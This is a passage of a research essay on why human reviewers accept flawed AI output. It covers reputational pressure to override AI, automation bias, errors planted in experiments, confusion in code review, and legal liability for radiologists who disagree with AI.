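For *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2026), Almog hired 450 freelancers living in the United States in July 2025 through Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work. All had experience in data annotation or related work, so they were similar to the data raters who check material for AI companies. Each worker sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle or oven. Workers then saw the AI's answer and, if it differed from theirs, could keep their own or switch. They knew that the AI was right 85% of the time.

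The job paid $10. A human-resources specialist would score the workers, and 30% of them would get an offer to do the task again for $20. Almog told everyone that the specialist had been told to look for the people likely to be most accurate at the same task, again with the AI's help. For a third of the workers, the specialist would see only how many of their final answers were right. For the others, the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

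| | Evaluator saw accuracy only | Evaluator also saw reliance on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it disagreed | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| Final answers that were right | 79.1% | 76.4% |

The difference in first answers could easily be due to chance, but the other three are significant at the 1% level. These results are the same in the March 2026 version of the paper and Almog's November 2025 version.

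Workers whose reliance on the AI was visible overrode it more often, but their extra overrides were about as good as random ones. Almog tested this with a simulation that randomly discarded 14% of the switches to the AI's advice made by workers whose reliance was private. In the simulation, those workers' average gain from the AI fell from 23.8 points to 20.4, almost exactly the 20.3 points that workers with visible reliance actually gained. Workers with visible reliance also spent about two seconds longer on each first answer but were no more accurate.

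However, most of the unwise overriding must have had causes other than visibility, such as overconfidence. Workers whose reliance on the AI was private still kept their own answer in 36% of disagreements, compared with 44% for workers whose reliance was visible. Some of those refusals to switch were correct, but both groups' average scores were well below the roughly 85% a worker would have scored by switching every time.

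The experiment also supports Weitzner's prediction better than his explanation. In his model, an override impresses the manager because some workers are better than the algorithm. None of Almog's workers was more accurate alone than the AI. They may still have hoped to appear more accurate, and a worker can be surer than the AI about a particular image. Almog also fixed the number of second jobs in advance, partly so that workers would not worry that they might lose future work by relying on the AI. In Weitzner's model, workers override the algorithm to show that they are worth keeping, and that motive would probably be stronger in a company considering whether it still needs reviewers.

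### What the workers were afraid of showing

Half of the workers with visible reliance were also told that the specialist knew all the candidates had passed a careful screening and had a solid record on Upwork. Almog expected this to ease their worry and bring their behavior part of the way back toward that of the private group. But reliance on the AI fell by 4.6 points among workers who got the message and by 4.0 points among those who did not, a difference well within chance.

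Some workers explained that the message made them think the specialist would expect more of them, so they used the AI less. Almog concludes that image concerns are hard to remove, even when people know that their quality is recognized. That conclusion may be too strong, because the message praised all the candidates equally and so gave nobody an established reputation. A good record on Upwork also doesn't show that someone is good at recognizing blurred pictures. A manager who has worked with a reviewer for three years knows much more about her than the specialist knew about these workers.

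After the task, Almog told the workers that the firm would post public feedback on their profiles. To learn what they feared, Almog let each choose whether the closing sentence would praise their effort, their skill or their confidence in their own judgment. Almog also told the two visible groups that the feedback would show whether they had used the AI more or less than average.

Among workers in the private group, 57.3% chose effort, 30.8% skill and 11.9% confidence. In the visible groups, effort was still the most common choice at 48.7%, but the share choosing confidence rose to 25.8%. Many people seem to have thought heavy use of the AI would make them look unsure of themselves, and wanted to correct that impression. Almog had primed them to some extent by reminding them in the instructions that heavy reliance might concern future employers and that their chosen sentence could help, but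 didn't tell them which sentence to choose. In a later questionnaire, 283 workers rated confidence the least important of the three traits to show employers in general, but the most important in work done with AI.

Their fear was reasonable, judging by how they scored each other. Almog had 93 of the returning workers score 20 profiles of their colleagues, which showed only accuracy and reliance on the AI. Evaluators were more likely to be paired with someone they had scored highly, and they earned money for their partner's correct answers. Each extra percentage point of accuracy raised a profile's score by 1 point, and each extra percentage point of reliance lowered it by 0.36. Three more switches to the AI's answer therefore lowered a worker's score slightly more than one wrong answer did.

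In Almog's model, a worker who cares only about accuracy should switch to the AI's answer whenever she is less than 85% sure of her own, because the AI is right 85% of the time. If each switch also carries a reputational penalty equal to 0.36 of a correct answer, she should switch only when she is less than 49% sure (85 minus 36). When her confidence is between 49% and 85%, she protects her reputation by keeping her own answer, even though the AI's is more likely to be right.

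The evaluators may have been judging fairly. If two workers both finish with 80% right and one of them switched half as often, that worker must have got more images right unaided. An evaluator who suspected that a score on 50 images was partly luck might sensibly prefer that worker. Even a fair preference of this kind could give workers a reason to ignore good advice.

### The same effect without a career at stake

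In the field experiment, a better score could lead to more work. Almog removed this incentive in an earlier study, *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025). He gave the same kind of task to 220 people recruited through Prolific, a website for research participants. Each received $7, plus $5 if their final answer on one randomly chosen image was right. Everyone then joined a video call of a minute or two to hear whether they had won the bonus. Half of them knew beforehand that the caller would also tell them how much they had used the AI compared with the average.

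The caller was a stranger whose opinion could not affect participants' pay, but those expecting the review still switched to the AI's answer less often than the other group (39.5% of images compared with 44.0%) and were less accurate (78.2% compared with 80.9%). They lowered their chance of getting $5 to make a better impression on someone they would probably never meet again. Before the call, 42 of the 110 people expecting the review said they felt uncomfortable about the call, compared with 27 of the 110 in the other group.

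The fall was almost the same size as in the field experiment, which suggests that the effect can occur without career worries. It would then be hard to prevent the effect by promising reviewers that nobody will use their override rates in appraisals, since people seem to care what others think of them anyway.

Almog also found that the whole effect came from participants who were not white. He calls this analysis exploratory, and there was no such difference between ethnic groups in the field experiment, which had twice as many people, so the result may well be a fluke.

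### How colleagues judge people who use AI

*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 people that measured the penalty directly. The experiments found that people who use AI at work expect others to think them less competent and less motivated, and that others do. The comparison with human help is most relevant here. According to the team's 2024 poster, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work*, observers thought an employee who got help from AI was lazier and less competent than one who got help elsewhere or no help. In a hiring task with real incentives, people who did not use AI themselves were less likely to hire someone who did.

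These results connect the second explanation to research on help seeking. According to PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price*, the experiments were based on the idea that observers might attribute AI use to personal weakness rather than to a hard task, as they sometimes do with requests for help. If so, accepting an AI's answer amounts to asking for help in public, and a reviewer can avoid the embarrassment by rejecting it.

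In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) had reviewers assess identical code but varied the description of how an engineer had produced it. Reviewers who believed the engineer had used AI rated the engineer's competence 9% lower on average, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. Almog also cites a study in which physicians rated colleagues who relied on generative AI as having weaker clinical skills.

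All of these people were using AI to do their own work, which is different from reviewing what an AI has done. If a company's agents write code and the company asks a programmer to check it, nobody can accuse her of using AI as a shortcut. But she might look lazy or timid if she approved all of it. Almog's annotators were in between, since they gave their own answer first and then decided whether the AI's was better.

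The penalty may also shrink as AI becomes ordinary. *Inspired or entitled?* argues that once AI tools are standard practice, observers learn less about a person from whether they use them, and that people also respond to the quality of the work. This would weaken the stigma of using AI more than the pressure to override it, because colleagues in a team where everybody reviews AI output can still compare how often each person accepts it.

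### Judges who override an algorithm

Bail judges' overrides are among the most consequential that researchers have studied closely. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined a large city in the eastern United States where an algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again before trial, then recommended release or detention. The judge made the final decision. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), the judges overrode 12% of release recommendations and 54% of detention recommendations.

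A judge who releases more people will usually see more misconduct, even if her judgment is excellent. The researchers therefore compared the misconduct under each judge with what would have happened if the algorithm had chosen the same share of defendants to release. Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released, so the researchers estimated it, relying on the fact that cases reached the judges more or less at random.

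They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than overriding at random would have. Overall, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than under the algorithm. The remaining 10% of judges beat it, apparently because they made good use of information the algorithm lacked.

Both groups of judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for similar defendants. Weitzner's model produces the same pattern in the example above, where strong and weak workers each override in about 30% of cases. If weak judges had known their limits and cared only about accuracy, they should have overridden far less often than the strong ones.

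But weak judges may not know that they are weak. Angelova and colleagues did not test whether reputation played a part, and their evidence points to ordinary errors of judgment, which judges can make without wanting to look clever. The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an out-of-state address. They also became much more likely to detain low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

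A second study of judges fits poorly with the reputational view. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied judges facing competitive elections, when public scrutiny is greatest. Just before an election, these judges were much more likely to follow the algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants. Afterwards they went back to normal, and misconduct rates barely changed. In this case more scrutiny led to fewer overrides, whereas Almog found that it led to more.

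The two findings are compatible if judges and annotators have different audiences. Almog's evaluator saw how often a worker agreed with the AI. Voters seldom see how often a judge agrees with an algorithm, but they may well hear about a released defendant who commits a violent crime. A judge who wants to impress voters therefore has a reason to detain risky defendants, and can do so by following the algorithm when it recommends detention. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found that lenient recommendations also made judges more lenient in borderline cases, possibly because the recommendation protected them from blame if things went wrong.

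### Whether reviewers would override or keep quiet

Almog's tasks made overriding unusually easy. The worker had already chosen an answer, so overriding the AI meant keeping that answer. The programmer has no function of her own, so to override the agent she has to write one. That may take an afternoon, and she will get the blame if her version charges customers twice, whereas approving the agent's version takes a second. Pressure to look independent would therefore probably lead her to rewrite the function less often than to show independence in an easier way, such as asking the agent to rename a variable.

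The pictures were simple too. Each had one right answer, which the AI gave without an explanation, and workers needed no specialist knowledge to understand the choice. A reviewer of code or a medical report may not understand the output well enough to form a different opinion. Weitzner's low-skill worker can bluff because he always has a signal of his own, however poor, but a reviewer who cannot follow the resending function has no opinion to bluff with.

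Workers in both of Almog's experiments also could not ask questions; they could only keep their answer or switch. So the results don't show whether someone who overrides AI to look confident would also avoid asking for an explanation, though the feedback choices suggest that she might. If people fear looking unsure of their own judgment, they might avoid asking a colleague what a function does because the question could make them look unsure.

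The wish to avoid looking less able could therefore explain both why people don't ask for help, as in the first explanation, and why they override AI needlessly, as in the second. People in the Indian villages stayed at home because visiting the adviser revealed low ability, while people in Almog's experiments disagreed with the AI because agreeing seemed to reveal it. Both groups lost something by trying to protect how they looked to the person watching.

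The programmer's behavior should then depend on what her colleagues and managers can see. She has a reason to reject some of the agent's changes if her manager has a dashboard showing how often each reviewer accepts them, and a reason not to ask questions if the whole team can read them in a thread. If both are true, she might rewrite the parts she understands and approve the parts she doesn't. Her record would then show a reasonable number of corrections, but they would all be in the places where the agent's work least needed checking.

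If people see only the failures, she should behave more like the judges before an election and choose whatever would be easiest to defend if customers complained. Depending on the company, that might be the agent's version or a second opinion.

Managers can change how agreeing with an AI looks to colleagues. Almog points to a 2025 study by Grimon and Mills of child protection workers who decided which reported families to investigate. Their managers encouraged them to consult an algorithm in team meetings and taught them what information they had that the algorithm lacked. Unlike many such projects, this one improved decisions, and Almog suggests that the open encouragement may have reduced the stigma of using the tool. The training could equally explain the improvement.

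A company that tested whether reviewers ask more questions in private could also vary whether managers see how often each reviewer overrides the AI. If concern for reputation drives both behaviors, reviewers should ask fewer questions when their questions are visible and override the AI more often when managers can see their override rates. If visibility changed neither, the company would need another explanation for why its reviewers approve outputs they should question. The most likely one is that they never noticed anything wrong.

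## The view that reviewers notice nothing to ask about

A reviewer who feels no doubt has no question to hold back. The programmer in the payment example may read the function that waits and resends a payment, recognize a common way to handle a dropped connection, and approve it without thinking of a double charge. A promise from her manager that nobody will think less of her for asking would not lead her to question the code.

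A programmer who saw the danger but was too embarrassed to mention it might ask about it through a private channel. The programmer who noticed nothing instead needs more time, more knowledge of payments or a clearer view of what the code does.

Researchers have tested this explanation fairly directly by giving people wrong answers from an AI and counting how many they accepted. People accepted between about a fifth and four-fifths of the wrong answers, depending on the task and the type of error. Most participants had no colleague to impress, so fear of looking incompetent can't have been the main reason they accepted them.

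### Why an error can pass unnoticed

The best-known reason is automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, traces the idea to aviation studies. It describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were right, to make the product seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

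Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These gaps overstate how much wrong suggestions hurt accuracy compared with working alone, because the right suggestions presumably helped. Still, the very experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

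People also defer more when an answer is hard to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. It adds that explanations from the AI don't reliably help and sometimes increase trust in a wrong recommendation. This suggests that reviewers would defer most on long changes to unfamiliar code, where they have the most to ask.

Fluent writing may add to the problem. When a human colleague doesn't understand his own code, he often describes it vaguely, which warns the reviewer. An AI agent can describe a faulty function as clearly as a sound one, so the reviewer loses that warning. This is plausible, but *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that none of the studies it found had tested it directly. A good test would show reviewers the same error in either polished or clumsy prose and compare how many in each group caught it.

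Reviewers can also overestimate how well they understand something. In experiments published in 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zippers, then had them write out how the devices worked. People lowered their ratings after trying. A programmer who approves a function rarely has to explain it, so she may never discover the gaps in her understanding.

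Attention may also fade when errors are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported that people searching cluttered images for a tool missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. If code reviewers behave the same way, they will catch a smaller share of errors as AI agents improve.

But fewer errors would get through in total. In 10,000 images, Wolfe's searchers would miss 350 tools if 5,000 were present and 30 if 100 were present. A better agent could therefore make the company's code safer while making its reviewers worse at catching the remaining errors.

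An AI can also draw attention away from an error by pointing out something else. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study where expert developers reviewed code with help from AI-written reviews. They found more minor problems but no more serious ones, and they didn't save time or feel more confident. If the agent's summary of the payment change focuses on error messages, the programmer will probably study those messages.

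### Reasoning problems with a wrong assistant

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with short reasoning problems that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the first experiment, 359 people tried to solve seven such problems in a laboratory. A third worked alone. The others could consult an AI chatbot and were free to reject its answers. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short justification.

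People with a chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the problems. When they consulted it and its answer was wrong, they followed that answer 79.8% of the time. People working alone solved 45.8% of the problems, while those with a chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. The 79.8% figure overstates how much the chatbot misled people, because many would have given the same wrong answers anyway. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure, although it also includes problems on which people never opened the chat.

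Two details of the experiment count against fear as the explanation. Participants sat in private cubicles, so no colleague could see them struggle. Those using the chatbot also reported more confidence, averaging 77.0 out of 100 compared with 65.3 for people working alone, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. If they had been hiding doubts, they should have reported low confidence when asked privately.

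The second experiment added a 30-second limit per problem for about half of its 485 participants. The limit made people less accurate overall but didn't reliably change how well they told right advice from wrong. In the third, with 450 people, Shaw and Nave offered some participants $0.20 and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and told them after each problem whether they were right.

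| | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Right when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Right when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Rejected a wrong answer after consulting the chatbot | 20.0% | 42.3% |

Rejections of wrong answers more than doubled, so some of the earlier acceptance came from a lack of effort. But even people with money at stake and constant feedback followed most of the wrong answers they received. Wrong advice also cost them about 19 points of accuracy compared with working alone, while it cost the other group 12. Pay and feedback seem to have made people think harder in general without giving them any special protection against the chatbot. (The figures for working alone rest on one problem per person, so they are rough.)

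Shaw and Nave introduced pay and feedback together, so nobody can tell which of them helped. This matters for code review because a company can easily pay for caught errors, but it often can't tell a reviewer the same day whether her approval was right.

### Emissions tables and a small bonus

The largest of these experiments used a task much closer to a data rater's work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports on greenhouse gases. Each person saw 10 tables, each with a claim about a figure in it, such as 533 tonnes for a certain type of emissions in 2020, and marked the claim correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the errors themselves, and they measured performance on the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

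People caught some types of error far more often than others. They caught 82% of simple slips, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of errors that broke one of the rules for what counted as a valid figure, although the rules were printed at the bottom of every screen. Random guessing would have caught 50%, so the figures that broke a rule must have looked convincing.

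More suspicion would not have solved this. One table came with a correct figure that people could verify only if they knew two ways of accounting for purchased electricity, and just 21% judged it properly. Lack of knowledge led people to reject a right answer, just as it led them to accept wrong ones. The missing safeguard in the payment code is an error of this kind. A programmer could spot a misspelled name in the resending function without knowing anything about payments, but she would notice the missing safeguard only if she knew there should be one.

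Half of the participants could win a £0.75 bonus if they finished in the most accurate 10%. The bonus made no meaningful difference. Either it was too small and too unlikely to matter, or people were already doing their best and the task was hard. Beck and colleagues also made the first three AI figures all correct for some participants and all incorrect for others, which barely affected how participants treated the rest. Three examples are too few to show whether attention fades after months of good answers.

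Another result suggests that people sometimes notice errors without reporting them. Participants who had to type in the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong flagged fewer figures than the others did, including both incorrect and correct ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the gap disappeared in an analysis that controlled for other differences. Some of them probably noticed a problem but let it pass to avoid having to fix it. An experiment that counts only accepted errors would record this as failure to notice.

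Attitudes toward AI mattered more than money. Among the 1,230 people who had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, those who liked AI and automation missed more errors. The skeptics rejected more correct figures but were more accurate overall. This is a correlation, so making someone more skeptical might not make them a better reviewer.

### Physicians who had training, or a source to check

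Professional knowledge and a warning ought to help reviewers notice problems in AI output. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

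Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Scores for diagnostic reasoning averaged 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. The flawed advice also lowered the accuracy of the physicians' leading diagnoses by an adjusted 18 points.

Those averages include the three untampered cases. If the two groups did equally well on those, the whole loss came from the other three, where scores would have been about 28 points lower for reasoning and 37 points lower for the leading diagnosis. The course clearly didn't fully protect the physicians, but it may have helped somewhat, since there was no untrained group to compare them with.

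A reviewer might protect herself by checking the AI's sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians in dermatology answer 16 questions each. After answering each question, the physician saw the AI's answer with its citations, judged whether each cited source supported that answer, and could then change her own answer.

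The AI helped overall. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and physicians corrected 110 wrong answers while abandoning 23 right ones. But in 48 cases the physician was right and the AI was wrong, and these show how checking can fail. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that none of the sources supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where they judged that at least one did.

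These physicians almost certainly noticed a conflict, because they had just written down a different answer. They looked into it and were reassured. The numbers are small, and physicians the AI had already persuaded may have read its sources more generously, although the researchers told everyone to judge the sources separately. Trusting a supported answer was also generally sensible. On the questions that three physicians rated, the AI was right 92.9% of the time when most of them found a supporting source and 65.8% otherwise.

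Reviewers who have not formed their own view probably do worse, because they have no view that the AI's output could contradict. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which even physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion first. The programmer is in this position because the agent finishes the code before she starts reading it.

None of these experiments measured how people review an AI's work in an ordinary job. In three of them, the researchers also made the AI wrong about half the time, far more often than a company would tolerate from a tool it used every day. Judging by Wolfe's image searches, reviewers of a more reliable AI would miss a larger share of its errors than these participants did.

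### When everyone else seems to understand

Fear and failure to notice can also reinforce each other. *When Social Comparison Goes Awry* (Miller and McFarland, 2024) describes a professor who pauses during a complex lecture to ask for questions. The students are bewildered, but they look around, see calm faces and keep their hands down. Simply Psychology's *Pluralistic Ignorance* explains that each student takes the others' silence as a sign that they understood, even though he is also silent and did not understand.

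Dale Miller and Cathy McFarland tested this in experiments published in 1987. They gave groups of students an article they had deliberately made almost impossible to follow, and said that anyone with serious difficulty could come and ask the experimenter for help. The students didn't go for help, and they tended to believe that the others had understood the article better. Miller and McFarland proposed that people think embarrassment holds them back more than it holds back others, so when someone else is silent, they look for a different reason.

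The students knew they were confused, so the experiment is evidence that fear, not failure to notice, kept them quiet. Their inference from others' silence is more relevant here. Suppose two programmers have already approved the payment change without comment, and a third is slightly puzzled by the resending function. She may conclude that anyone who knows payments finds it obvious, attribute her puzzlement to her own lack of knowledge, and stop considering that the code might be wrong.

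If someone asked her in private whether she had seen any problem in the change, she could honestly say no. A survey would count her as having noticed nothing, even though her colleagues' embarrassed silence was the cause. Or her colleagues may have been silent because they never read the function. It is easy to assume that silent reviewers understood the code when they never looked at it, and the code review record is the same in both cases.

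This is an inference from students to programmers, but it suggests that the first few reviewers of a change have particular influence, because if one of them asks a question, everyone who comes later learns that the code is not obvious.

### An example with 100 flawed outputs

A company can't tell why reviewers leave flawed outputs unchallenged just by counting challenges. Suppose an AI produces 100 flawed outputs, and reviewers notice something odd in 40 of them, think 30 of those are worth raising, and challenge only 15.

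| Invented case | Noticed | Worth raising | Challenged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 30 | 15 |
| Nobody is afraid to speak | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Reviewers notice twice as much | 80 | 60 | 30 |
| Both changes | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| A fearless team that notices half as much | 20 | 15 | 15 |

If fear is the only reason people don't raise a doubt they consider worth raising, removing all fear doubles the number of challenges. Doubling what reviewers notice also doubles the number, and doing both quadruples it because the two effects multiply.

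In the last row, a fearless team notices only 20 of the flaws and challenges 15, the same number as the frightened team in the first row. If both companies spent a year persuading people that questions are welcome, the frightened team could reach 30 challenges, while the fearless team would stay at 15. The fearless team's managers might then wrongly conclude that they had not tried hard enough.

The type of error also matters. If reviewers noticed errors at the rates Beck and colleagues measured, and everything else stayed as in the first row, they would challenge about 31 of 100 simple slips but only about 12 of 100 errors that take knowledge of the rules to notice. The team would seem more afraid to challenge the difficult errors, although its fear was the same for both types.

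Real reviewers will not follow the arithmetic exactly. The extra problems a reviewer finds by reading more closely are likely to be subtler, and it is harder to decide whether to raise a vague unease than a swapped digit. Reviewers who notice twice as many problems might therefore challenge fewer than twice as many.

### Tests that separate fear from failure to notice

A company could estimate the missing numbers with three kinds of test.

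| Test | Result if reviewers are afraid | Result if reviewers notice nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ask reviewers privately how confused they were, and compare this with the questions they asked in public | Much private confusion, few public questions | Little private confusion, few public questions |
| Let some reviewers ask questions anonymously | They ask more | They ask about as much as before |
| Plant known errors, then ask reviewers privately what was wrong | They name errors in private that they did not mention in the review | They do not name the errors in private either |

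Private ratings are easy to collect, but asking for a rating can change it. A programmer asked to rate how well she understood the resending function may reread it and discover a doubt she would not otherwise have had. It would be safer to ask after she has made her decision, and only about a random sample of changes. The survey also has to be private, because someone ashamed of a gap in her knowledge has little reason to admit it on a form her manager will read.

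Anonymity is difficult to arrange in code review. If the programmer is the only person assigned to the payment change, everyone knows who sent an anonymous question about it. To avoid this, the company could have several people review the same change, or give some reviewers an outside adviser who reports to nobody. Either arrangement could also make asking quicker, so the company would need to make public questions equally quick before attributing a rise in questions to reduced fear.

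Planted errors give the clearest evidence of what reviewers notice, but only if they are mixed with sound outputs. A reviewer who flags everything would catch every planted error and still be useless. For this reason, Beck and colleagues counted the correct figures that people rejected. Planted errors should also be about as rare as real ones, which makes the test slow. At one error per 100 outputs, reviewers must check 10,000 outputs to encounter 100 errors. Someone must also make sure that no planted error reaches a customer.

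The most informative study would combine all three by planting errors, randomly assigning reviewers to ask in public or in private, and afterwards asking everyone what they had seen. That would yield all the proportions in the example.

Existing studies each do part of this. Shaw and Nave planted errors and collected private confidence ratings, but their participants had no colleague to question. Chanda and colleagues recorded what physicians thought of the AI's sources, but nobody else was listening. For code, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for controlled and field studies of automation bias and fatigue among people who review AI-written changes. Its own evidence, like most existing evidence, comes from reviewers' self-reports.

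### Confused code reviewers

The closest thing to a comparison of reviewers' private confusion with their public questions predates AI agents. In *Confusion in Code Reviews*, Ebert, Castor and colleagues surveyed developers between November 2017 and April 2018, receiving 54 usable replies, and separately analyzed 307 comments expressing confusion in Android code reviews. About 41% of those who answered the question said they were confused at least half of the time when reviewing code, and only 10% said they never were.

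These reviewers noticed that they were confused, which counts against failure to notice as a complete explanation. When asked how they coped, they most often said they asked for information. But the people who reply to a survey about confusion may be unusually aware of it. Of the nearly 3,800 Android developers who received the invitation, 17 replied. A survey also can't measure how often people misunderstood the code without feeling confused.

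An earlier study by the same team, *Confusion Detection in Code Reviews*, allows a rough estimate of how much confusion people expressed in public. Ebert, Castor and colleagues collected 140,006 Android reviews and picked out about 208,000 comments containing words that can signal uncertainty, such as "maybe". They read a sample and judged that about a fifth expressed confusion, which scales up to about 41,000 comments. If each of these was in a different review, 29% of the reviews would contain one, so that is the most the share could be on this estimate.

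Even on the lowest reading of their answers, respondents to the later survey were confused in about a third of the reviews they did. Since confused comments surely cluster in difficult reviews, the gap between felt and expressed confusion is probably wider than the one between 29% and 33%. Fear may explain some of this gap. Reviewers also reported studying the code until they understood it or talking to a colleague in person, neither of which leaves a comment. Most respondents had not written the comments, so the comparison is only suggestive.

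Reviewers were most often confused because the author had not explained why the change was needed. Doubts about qualities such as readability and speed came second, and unfamiliarity with the existing code third. An AI agent can easily give a reason for every change. This will help when the reason is right, but it may also remove the confusion that prompts reviewers to ask questions, while leaving them just as unfamiliar with the code. If so, reviewers of AI-written changes would report less confusion and miss more errors, though nobody seems to have tested this.

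Nine statements in the survey described approving a change blindly, eight as an effect of confusion and one as a way of coping with it. One respondent said the worst response to confusion is to "approve the change and hope your coworker knows what they're doing". In the survey of 239 practitioners behind *Plausible Is Not Enough*, people said that when they were still uncertain about a change, they were more likely to withhold approval if AI had written it. But they can do this only when they feel uncertain, and they may act differently in practice.

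Embarrassment doesn't always keep people quiet. One Android developer wrote in a public comment, "I'm embarrassed to admit it, but I still don't understand this bug." Slides by Ebert and colleagues quote another reviewer, who gave a change the top approval score and added, "Though I don't really understand why ValueObject moved to runtime". This reviewer noticed a gap in understanding and said so publicly, so neither fear nor failure to notice explains the approval. The reviewer may have decided that the answer was not worth delaying the change for.

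## The view that silence is a reasonable response to rules, pay and liability

The Android reviewer who gave a change the top score without fully understanding it may have seen no reason to delay it. According to the fourth explanation, many silent reviewers act the same way. They have a doubt and would not mind admitting it, but challenging the output would take time, reduce their pay or expose them to legal risk, while approving it will probably do them no harm.

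A sensible programmer could reach this conclusion. Suppose she thinks there is a 2% chance that the resending function charges customers twice, and asking the payments team would take her half an hour. A double charge would cost the company $50,000. If someone traced it to her approval, which she thinks is as likely as not, she would spend about five hours on explanations and repairs. Her expected loss from staying silent is three minutes (2% of half of five hours), so she approves the change without asking. The company's expected loss is $1,000, far more than half an hour of her pay.

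If the agent were much better, the company might agree with her. If the chance of a double charge were 0.05%, the company's expected loss would be $25, which is probably less than half an hour of her time costs. Her silence is a problem only when it makes sense for her but not for the people the review protects.

This section counts a disadvantage of speaking up only if an outsider could find it in a contract, a work rule, the law or a company's treatment of people who spoke up. If embarrassment also counted, every silence would be a reasonable response, and the explanation would predict nothing.

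### How mock jurors judge doctors who disagree with an AI

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes an experiment that Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in the journal NEJM AI in 2025. More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits against a radiologist. In one, the radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, the radiologist had missed a chest abnormality, which delayed treatment, and the patient died.

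Each case had five versions. One didn't mention AI. In the other four, an AI had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also learned how often the AI made mistakes.

In the brain case, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when there was no AI. Half did so when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found it. The radiologist made the same mistake each time, so the AI's correct answer alone added almost 20 points to the share who blamed the radiologist. The fall from 56% to 50% could be due to chance if each version had about 270 participants.

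Jurors were more lenient when they knew the AI could be wrong. When the AI had also missed the bleed, telling jurors how often its all-clears were wrong reduced the share siding with the patient from half to a third. Bernstein thinks people otherwise tend to assume AI is always right.

The team then tested whether the radiologist's way of working mattered. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, an early version of a paper published in Nature Health in March 2026, 282 people read the brain case. This time the AI always flagged the scan and the radiologist always overruled it. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI's result and then again with it.

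Among participants who read about a radiologist missing the bleed after a single reading, 106 of 142 (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) when the radiologist missed it after reading the scan twice. But the radiologist who read the scan twice had also formed an opinion before seeing the AI's, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that from the effect of the second reading. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that it is also unknown whether a double reading would help if the AI had missed the bleed too. Double reading also takes longer, which Bernstein described to AJMC as a likely trade-off for radiology practices.

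Grayson Baird, who worked on both studies, described the radiologist's position in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you". He therefore expects radiologists to go along with the AI, which would lead to unnecessary tests that cause patients worry and discomfort.

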